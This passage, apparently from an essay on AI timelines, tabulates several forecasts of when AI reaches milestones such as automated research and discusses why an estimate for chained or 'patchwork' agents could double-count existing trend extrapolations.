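|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI research mostly automated | 2027 | Hundreds of thousands of copies do the research |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats top professionals in all desk jobs | 2047 to 2050 | No separate role |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | 2030 | Matters mainly for what copies could do afterwards |
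| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | No separate role |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 | Affects the odds of an explosion, with no separate effect on the date |
| Christiano | Much faster progress | 2027 or 2028 | Vast numbers of agents follow from automated research |

When the number of agents matters in these forecasts, it is nearly always because many copies of a strong general model do AI research and produce a better model. None of the forecasts includes a separate probability for patchwork AGI.

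A forecaster who adds a separate estimate for chaining would have to avoid counting it twice. Most extrapolated trends, such as METR's time horizons and scores on OSWorld, already come from models in harnesses, and some of the best scores come from several runs or several agents. Extrapolating these trends assumes that harnesses and teams will keep improving as they have. If the 40% for "single models" came from such a trend, it already includes part of the 20% for chaining.
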